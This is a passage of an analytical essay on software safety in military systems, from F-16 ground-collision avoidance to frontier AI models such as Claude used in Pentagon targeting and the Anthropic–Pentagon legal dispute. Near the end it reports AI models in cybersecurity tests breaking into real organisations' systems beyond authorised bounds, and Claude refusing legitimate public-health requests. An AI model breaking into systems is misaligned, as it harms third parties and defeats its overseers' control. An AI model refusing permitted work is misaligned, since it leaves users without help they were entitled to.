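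SUBSAFE also has an unusually clear definition of failure. Everyone agrees that seawater in the engine room is a failure, and they can recognise it without understanding the captain's plan. The same approach can make software safer where its worst outcome is as easy to recognise.

### A system that waits until the last moment

F-16s sometimes fly into the ground because their pilots lose consciousness in tight turns, become disorientated in cloud, or concentrate on a target for too long. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed a system to prevent these crashes, says on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from aircraft that fly into terrain while still under control.

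The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's position and path with a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts whether the aircraft would clear the ground if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. The system does not intervene until it is almost too late for that manoeuvre to work, then performs it and returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows why engineers can check this. An aircraft pulling out of a dive follows roughly part of a circle. If it flies at speed *v*, dives at an angle *θ* and bends its path upwards with acceleration *a*, it loses a height of about

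*h* = *v*² (1 − cos *θ*) / *a*

An aircraft pulling out of a 45-degree dive at 250 metres a second, with an acceleration of four times gravity, loses about 470 metres of height. In a 60-degree dive it loses about 800. The real system also has to allow for wind, weight, the time the aircraft takes to roll and errors in the map, but engineers can measure all of these. They can calculate when the system should act, then fly the dive at a safe height above imaginary ground and check that the system acts at the right moment.

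Testers also have to check for the opposite mistake, pulling up too early. That could spoil an attack or cause a collision with another aircraft, and pilots would switch the system off, so the designers made it wait. AFRL and NASA engineers developed and flight-tested the system before the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, and pilots can override it, according to Defence Blog.

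Within four months it had saved two pilots, its programme manager told Air Force Magazine. In the first case it pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack "at the very last possible second". The published totals have grown since:

| Source | Aircraft credited as saved | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| AFRL | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 F-16s | 13 |
| EurAsian Times | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not given |

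Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* comes from the aircraft's manufacturer, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* is a news report. The two sources probably give different totals mainly because they were published at different times. The number of pilots is higher than the number of F-16s because some F-16s have two seats.

Some of the pilots counted as "saves" might have pulled up in time by themselves. The clearest cases involve pilots who could not have done so. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two who passed out over the Nevada test range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 in the other, and both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up. AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes, but this is a developer's estimate, and a dozen saves are too few to confirm it.

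### Putting a limit on something nobody understands

Auto GCAS already limits fighter pilots, whose behaviour nobody can fully explain or predict. The same design could limit a learned component that flies the aircraft.

The system uses a method engineers call run-time assurance. Many times a second, it checks whether the pull-up manoeuvre would still clear the ground if it began at the next check. If it would, whoever is flying keeps control. If not, the system starts the manoeuvre immediately, while there is still room. An aircraft that can recover at the start therefore always remains able to, whatever the pilot or the learned component commands.

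For the argument to hold, the contractor has to understand only the map, the sensors, the manoeuvre and the switch that transfers control, all of which it can analyse and test by traditional methods. It does not need to know how the pilot thinks or what a network learned in training. It can also retrain the learned component without repeating the analysis and tests, as long as the new version cannot affect any of those four things.

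This result supports the optimist more strongly than the shuttle's record does. The shuttle team kept its software safe by understanding it extremely well, at great expense, whereas a firm using this design does not need to understand every part of the system.

But the argument fails if any of its assumptions is false. For example, the system will not avoid a new radio mast that is missing from the map. If the learned component processes the system's altitude signal, one error can make both fail. The design also needs a safe manoeuvre to fall back on and a simple rule for when to use it.

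The armoured vehicle's camera-guided gun meets these conditions only in part. Its interlock can stop the gun firing into forbidden sectors, and could also limit how many rounds it fires without a new command. But no simple measurement distinguishes an enemy vehicle from a bus on the same road. A device that blocked shots at buses would need the same ability to recognise objects that makes the module hard to trust.

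Holding fire can also be dangerous. An F-16 that climbs away from a mountain loses a few seconds, but if an armed vehicle does not shoot at a real attacker, its crew may be killed. Since neither firing nor holding fire is always safe, the risk has to be limited in some other way, such as keeping the gun out of places where civilians drive.

### The conditions behind the good records

The three programmes shared several conditions, though not always in the form that their admirers describe:

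| Condition | How the programmes met it | Main cost | Did it require understanding the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled requirements | NASA approved every change to the shuttle's software; the sea and the ground hardly change | Months of specification | Yes |
| A buyer that pays and understands | NASA ran the software contract directly; Navy engineers set SUBSAFE's rules | Permanent expert staff | Yes |
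| Authority to stop | A signature before each shuttle flight; certification before a submarine dives deep | Delays | Only enough to recognise a serious doubt |
| Slow change | Months of simulator tests for each change to the shuttle's software | Late improvements | No, but it gave people time to understand |
| A narrow definition of failure | Flooding; flying into the ground | Little money, but other dangers stay uncovered | No |

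NASA and its contractors made more than 2,000 changes to the shuttle software's requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, although its success is often attributed to stable requirements. The column in Communications of the ACM credits a strict process for approving changes. This makes the example more useful to military buyers, who can seldom prevent an enemy from forcing changes to requirements but can control how those changes are made.

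The most expensive of these conditions was NASA's role as buyer. NASA contracted for the software separately from the spacecraft, so the programmers answered to it directly, and it built its own facilities for producing and testing the software. Pentagon offices that could not get a data scientist to help write a contract are far less equipped to do this. Fishman also notes that the shuttle group had one product and one knowledgeable customer, and that money was not its main constraint.

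Changing the software slowly was less expensive but took longer. The contractor typically tested a change in its simulators for about nine months before further testing. United Space Alliance (2001), the company that later ran the shuttle for NASA, described its checks as specialised for relatively small changes and had to adapt them for a large one. A supplier that replaces a whole AI model every few months could not use these checks without adapting them.

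The authority to stop a launch depended on people as much as on rules. In August 1984, hours before a space shuttle launch, IBM warned NASA about the timing of the commands that drop the boosters. Engineers believed the hardware could handle the timing, but NASA ordered a quick test, found that it could not, and delayed the flight to correct the software. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching the shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers and NASA went ahead, and seven people died. Both warnings came from contractors at the last minute, but in 1984 a test could settle the question within hours. In 1986 the engineers had only incomplete data, and NASA in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

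A warning about a learned component will usually resemble the second case, because an engineer who has seen a module misread two ambulances cannot settle with a single test whether it is safe. Authority to stop then does little good unless the official who holds it will act on incomplete evidence. Even the shuttle team could lose some of its discipline when conditions got worse. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (Orr, 2010) reports problems with morale and staff turnover, which were worst between 1993 and 1998, while aerospace companies were merging. Fishman published his admiring article in the middle of that period.

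## Frontier AI models in military use

American forces now use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to draft reports and to rank targets for air strikes. The developer of such a model sells it to millions of people, replaces it every few months and cannot fully explain how it will behave. The team behind the space shuttle's software, by contrast, had one product, one customer and months to check each change.

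### How a model reaches a unit

The best-documented case is the AI company Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026, and the two sides had to describe in court how the military receives the model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Many of them rest on Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work.

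Anthropic trains each model and hands over a finished copy to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the copy then test its security and behaviour. Evaluators give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. An integrator such as Palantir connects the model to its own product, and a military unit uses that product on a classified network.

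The delivered copy does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To correct a fault, the company has to train a new model, which the hosts and the Pentagon test before it replaces the old one.

| Who | What they test | What they can change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model in general, before delivery | Can offer a new model but cannot reach the delivered copy |
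| Cloud host | The security of each new model | Its own hosting service |
| Integrator | Should test the model inside its product | Its own software, and how that software uses the model |
| Pentagon | Security, and answers to realistic prompts | Can approve, refuse or remove the model |
| Unit | Runs no formal tests, but may notice errors in use | Can stop relying on the product |

The entries for the integrator and the unit describe what each is in a position to do, because the lawsuit mainly concerned Anthropic and the Pentagon. The integrator's tests matter because a model that answers well on its own may do badly when another firm's software gives it incomplete data.

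A fixed copy protects the military from a supplier's sudden changes. In 2025 the AI company xAI altered the standing instructions for its public chatbot, Grok, which then praised Adolf Hitler. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute cited the incident in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* as evidence that AI companies could have too much control over military systems. Anthropic could not alter a delivered copy of Claude Gov in this way.

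But the developer also can no longer monitor how its product is used. The public version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful use and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, so someone in the government would have to read and act on them.

The Pentagon also has limited insight into the models. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its model weights. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the predecessor of the Pentagon's AI office, said the government could do much more with the weights than with access to the model alone.

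### Four contracts, then eight suppliers

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. When DefenseScoop asked how officials had checked the models, one official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Because the contracts were for prototypes, officials could reasonably have planned to assess each use as it came up. Khlaaf objected that even experiments can expose military data, and that errors from routine office work can affect later decisions.

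Much of the growth since then has been in office work. According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon's general AI service, GenAI.mil, started with Google's Gemini model for sensitive but unclassified information, and officials planned to add models for every level of classification. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that 1.5 million of its people were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December. Rogelberg (2026) calculates in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that this is about 43 per cent of the workforce, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the work is any good.

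Michael's example was a report to Congress that AI could draft in five hours instead of 200. Congress uses these reports to check on the Pentagon, so an invented figure could mislead the people responsible for catching problems, even though it would not directly injure anyone.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The eight, which do not include Anthropic, are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Kane has advised Congress and the Pentagon, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI.

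With more suppliers, the Pentagon can compare models and replace one that fails, but it also has more to test. If only four of the eight suppliers released a new model every three months, evaluators would receive 16 a year, or about one every 23 days. If they used the full 30 days that the Pentagon allows for each model, they would always have at least one test under way. They would also have to test the products that integrators build around each model.

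Agent Network is one of seven priority projects in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. It is meant to put AI agents into command systems such as Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, which will make the software in those systems harder to keep safe. Richard and colleagues found that agents undermine many of the assumptions behind ordinary tests. The first demonstrations of the priority projects were due in July, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed the deadline and by mid-August had not explained how the projects were going. The delay could mean that testers were being careful or that the work was behind schedule.

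### Claude in the campaign against Iran

US Central Command used Claude inside Palantir's version of Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Project Maven says it has since reached 5,000 targets in a day. The military confirmed using advanced AI tools and said humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

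Several people can check targets at once, so a rate of 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not necessarily mean that the checks are too quick. If each check took one person ten minutes, seven people on duty at all times could check 1,000 targets a day, and 35 could check 5,000. Outsiders would need to know how many people did the checks and how long they took to judge whether the checks were adequate. Ten minutes might well be too little, because American doctrine requires a positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike.

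Reports about Israel's Lavender system show how superficial human review can become. An investigation by +972 Magazine, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, found that the system had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10 per cent, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes. Reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person, so one reviewer could check the whole list in about five working weeks. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

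The last public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, so it made two and a half times as many mistakes. These figures predate Claude Gov and the Iran campaign, and the gap may have closed since. They also measure only how well Maven recognised objects, not how well Claude ranked targets.

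Kane and Chaudhry go further and claim that nobody, even inside the programme, can say how many of Maven's identifications over Iran were correct. As outsiders, they can hardly know what classified records contain. But the Pentagon has published no newer comparison of Maven with human analysts, even though intelligence officials want the system to support 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour.

A new comparison should also measure how well analysts do with Maven's help, because that is how the military uses it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends testing humans and AI working together. It describes an American programme in which test pilots supervised an AI in air combat and often took over too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Operators can therefore lose the benefit of a good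 system by distrusting it, as well as rely too much on a bad one.

### The strike on the school

An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to wider failures in American targeting, including outdated intelligence and unconnected databases, rather than a distinct AI error. They do not establish whether Maven or Claude handled information about the school at any stage. The strike therefore cannot be counted as a known AI failure, though the evidence does not rule out that AI played a part.

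Suppliers can learn from the strike in either case. A model that ranks targets relies on the records it receives. If a database still lists a school as a military building, the model can reason perfectly and still rank the school near the top. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander to the same kind of system failure. Evaluators would miss this kind of failure if they tested the model only on accurate records, so they need to include old and contradictory ones and check whether the model or the software around it warns the user.

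### The dispute over limits on use

Anthropic had always attached conditions to Claude's military use. By January 2026, these conditions allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The limits existed only in the contract because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them.

In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its conditions but kept two. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 then required similar wording in every AI contract. It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

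Anthropic had different reasons for its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. A developer is in a good position to judge how reliable its product is. His main argument about surveillance was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He may be right, but an AI company has no special authority on what the law should be.

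The Pentagon mainly argued that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. Michael said Anthropic had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call during a battle. Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not individual operations, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

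A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. By his account, the limits would have prevented little that the military wanted to do, and the disagreement was mostly about who sets them.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.

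On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military supplier could do any business with the company. The Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk, but it could not immediately do without Claude because the war with Iran was about to begin and Central Command relied on the model.

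### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in different courts.

Judge Lin's case in California concerned a law on the risk of an adversary sabotaging a national security system or maliciously adding something to it. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government produced no evidence of how the company could do this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law.

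The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April, an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic itself says it builds restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court held that the company's motives did not matter under this law.

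Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably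 rehear the case.

The request was still pending then. The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude and to bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. Lin's ruling never required the Pentagon to use Claude.

The courts disagreed more about the law than the technology. Lin was mainly concerned with whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and Katsas with what the company might build into it beforehand. Both concerns can be valid, since Anthropic cannot reach a delivered copy but did decide how to train it.

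A model can also refuse a legitimate task when nobody intended it to. In 2025 the public version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A refusal at a bad moment could cause more serious trouble for a military unit. Evaluators can look for such refusals by trying the unit's real tasks in advance, but a limited number of trials could miss a rare one. Switching from Anthropic to another developer does not remove this hazard, because other developers also train their models to decline some requests.

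### Warning the military without a veto

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered changes to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons also told the department to end contracts with companies that, like Anthropic, restrict what it can do with their technology. The memorandum named assurance, meaning work to show that AI is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars. It ordered standard test methods and a reserve of outside technical experts, but did not assign an office to lead the assurance work or provide money for it.

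There is a good case for the ban on limits. Voters can remove a government, and courts and Congress can restrain it, but they have much less control over an AI company's terms of use. With eight suppliers, a commander might also have to remember eight sets of rules. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Kane and Chaudhry also see problems in leaving decisions about military use to private companies, but they doubt that the Pentagon can be the only judge of proper use while its own checks are so weak.

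A company can warn the military about a weakness without claiming a veto. A developer could report the share of trials in which its model failed when choosing targets without human review, and describe those trials. The official who accepts the residual risk would still decide, but would know what that risk was. Adequate practice requires such warnings, and under *Boyle* they can also help protect the supplier in court. Nothing in Kane and Chaudhry's account of the memorandum suggests that it forbids them.

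Suppliers may still hesitate to report faults after what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. These statements are evidence of fear, but they do not show that any supplier has concealed a known fault. A programme office could reduce that risk by asking every supplier for the same list of failed tests and untested uses, so that no company has to be the only one disclosing problems.

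### When models surprised their makers

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had acted outside authorised bounds in tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that models taking part in cybersecurity evaluations had broken into the systems of real organisations. In OpenAI's case, the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Both companies paused some of their training, and Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI and outside researchers published reports on what had happened. OpenAI paused more work in September after a further incident.

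These incidents are strong evidence for the doubter's view. The companies had built the models, designed or commissioned the tests, and employed some of the world's leading specialists, but they did not foresee what the models would do. An integrator or a programme office is unlikely to predict their behaviour better.

An optimist can point out that the companies then disclosed embarrassing failures and stopped profitable work, at least for a while, in a highly competitive industry. A firm's practice can be adequate without foreseeing everything, provided that someone reports faults and someone with the power to act on them does so. Both happened here. But the pauses were mostly the companies' own decisions, so another developer in the same position might have carried on.

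When a developer stops training a new model, the copies it has already delivered keep running, so a pause protects military users only if somebody extends it to them. Anthropic cannot see or shut down Claude Gov, so the government itself would have to detect similar behaviour and remove the model. The risk depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only ranks targets on a screen has fewer ways to exceed its authority than an agent that can use other software, which is why the summer's incidents matter most for Agent Network.

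### Who tests the military versions

Congress has tried to improve the Pentagon's testing. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provided for three things:

- A sandbox, or controlled environment, for testing AI.
- A team from different parts of the department to evaluate AI models.
- A subcommittee to settle who is responsible for overseeing AI.

According to Kane and Chaudhry, none of the three existed by 18 August 2026, although all their deadlines had passed. The act also ordered a new AI institute at a university, but assigned it training and basic research rather than regular evaluations.

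Accounts of current testing are hard to reconcile. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud companies independently evaluate each new version of Claude. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on suppliers to assess their own products and lacks the capacity to evaluate these models at the scale it needs. Both accounts could be partly true if officials test every model but not very thoroughly. The court's account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could detect any tampering. The government had the opposite interest, but in officially justifying the ban it did not explain why its tests would miss hidden behaviour.

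In 2025 Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received a high-level cloud security authorisation. These approvals show that officials trusted the company and its hosts to protect sensitive information, but not that Claude gives correct answers about targets. Security approval alone can take 12 to 18 months, so the Pentagon cannot meet its 30-day target without shortening some step. Kane and Chaudhry therefore recommend quicker provisional security approvals for models that change often, along with a separate test of what the model can do, which nobody may relax.

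A model that does well on a general test still needs to be tested for its specific use. On one benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite, frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. This wide range shows how much performance can depend on the model and the task. However, such results go out of date as models improve, and answering trivia differs from reading an intelligence database.

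Outside researchers' tests of public models have the same limited use. Claude Gov has different safeguards and fewer restrictions on use than the public models, and the military connects it to data and software that the public cannot see. If the public version refuses a dangerous request or reports its uncertainty well, researchers still have to check whether the military version does the same inside Maven.

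Laboratories with security clearances could do this work. Kane and Chaudhry suggest MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already evaluate classified systems. They want these testers to compare each new model with human analysts on classified data, try to mislead it, and measure how carefully operators check its answers at the speed of a real campaign. The testing would cost money and might delay some models. Testers could reduce the delay by preparing the data and collecting the analysts' results before a new model arrives, leaving only the model's own trials to run.
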